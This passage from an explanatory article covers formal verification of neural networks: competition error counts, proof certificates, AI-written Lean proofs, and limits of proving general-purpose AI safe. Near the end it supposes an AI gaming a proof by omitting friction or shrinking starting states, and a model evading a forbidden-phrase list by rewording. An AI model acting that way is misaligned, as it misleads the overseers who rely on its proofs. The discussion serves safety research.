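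| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raised the counts because a counterexample that worked only with the tolerance could count as refuting another tool's proof, even if the proof was correct. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported the property as true.

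In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 3,164 problems solved by α,β-CROWN and one wrong answer. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers and a new tool, Agate, had 955. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

Mistakes also occur before the verifier starts. A coding error left nearly half the box out of Wu and colleagues' aircraft proof, so the solver's result was correct only for the part that was included.

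### Checking the proof separately

If a verifier outputs its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Farkas' lemma makes this possible for linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, and the weights serve as the proof.

For the example F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 from the section on α,β-CROWN, a counterexample would need y − 0.5x + 0.3 ≤ 0, where y = ReLU(x). Every ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and adding half of each gives y ≥ 0.5x. So y − 0.5x + 0.3 is at least 0.3, and no counterexample exists. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the weights ½ and ½, but the checker only multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

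Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for Marabou's proofs and proved that the checker is sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). For their results to be checked this way, other verifiers would each have to produce proofs that a checker can read. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require proofs eventually, but did not require them in 2026.

For control problems, the checker would need proven bounds for sines and products as well. The proofs would also be long. At one kilobyte per subdomain, a proof covering the lidar drone's 2.7 billion subdomains would take up 2.7 terabytes, although a checker could check and discard each piece as it arrives.

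### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

Programmers could also prove that a verifier's code is correct, but such proofs used to take a great deal of work. For example, the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

AI has made this work much faster. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) used AI agents to study three existing programs, write specifications for them and prove theorems, with almost no human labour. The agents produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. They wrote the proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote them. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

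The practice is still uncommon. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code remains too expensive for most production software.

These methods could remove bugs like the one in auto_LiRPA, but they would not shorten the search over states.

### Can anyone prove a general-purpose AI safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for much more capable AI systems. Each system would come with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. These correspond to the dynamics, specification and verifier of a control proof. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

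One argument for formal proof is that testing cannot rule out rare failures. Another is that proofs are easier to check than to find, so even an untrusted AI could write one, since a simple checker would reject any proof containing an error.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world need accurate models and measurements. He argued that the most serious threats, such as those involving biology, involve systems too complex to model in the necessary detail. A model can allow for ignorance by including wide disturbances, but widening them makes the claim harder to prove and may make it false. The one-variable example could tolerate an error of 10 percentage points in its growth rate, but not 15. Nobody knows a comparable limit for how people will respond to advice from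 an AI.

Size is another obstacle. The Lyapunov problems in VNN-COMP use a network with 275 parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. The competition also includes image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters, but those proofs cover only small changes to particular images. A language model accepts any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Better algorithms might avoid checking most of these prompts individually, as branch-and-bound does with states.

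Better algorithms would not supply a specification. "The rod stays within 57 degrees of vertical" is an inequality in one state variable, but "the system does not help anyone cause serious harm" cannot be written that way. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. A list of forbidden phrases would be precise, but a model could comply with it and still give dangerous instructions in other words.

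In the safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP, researchers turn requirements about language into precise ones that a verifier can check. One requirement is that a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, the researchers generate paraphrases of a question and use a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains these lists and use the verifier to try to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

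The resulting theorem covers only boxes of embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model produces from sentences. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the boxes, and many points inside them may not correspond to any sentence. The theorem also does not cover the language model itself.

Conventional software is more promising because many of its specifications can be exact. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in order. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, also co-wrote *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which collects 12,504 formal specifications to test whether AI can write programs and prove that the programs meet the specifications.

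In control, a general-purpose AI could likewise design a small controller and its Lyapunov function, and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN could check them without verifying the AI itself. People would still have to examine the model of the physical system and the specification, particularly if the AI wrote those too. An AI could make the proof easier by omitting friction or shrinking the set of starting states, and the verifier would still return "verified".
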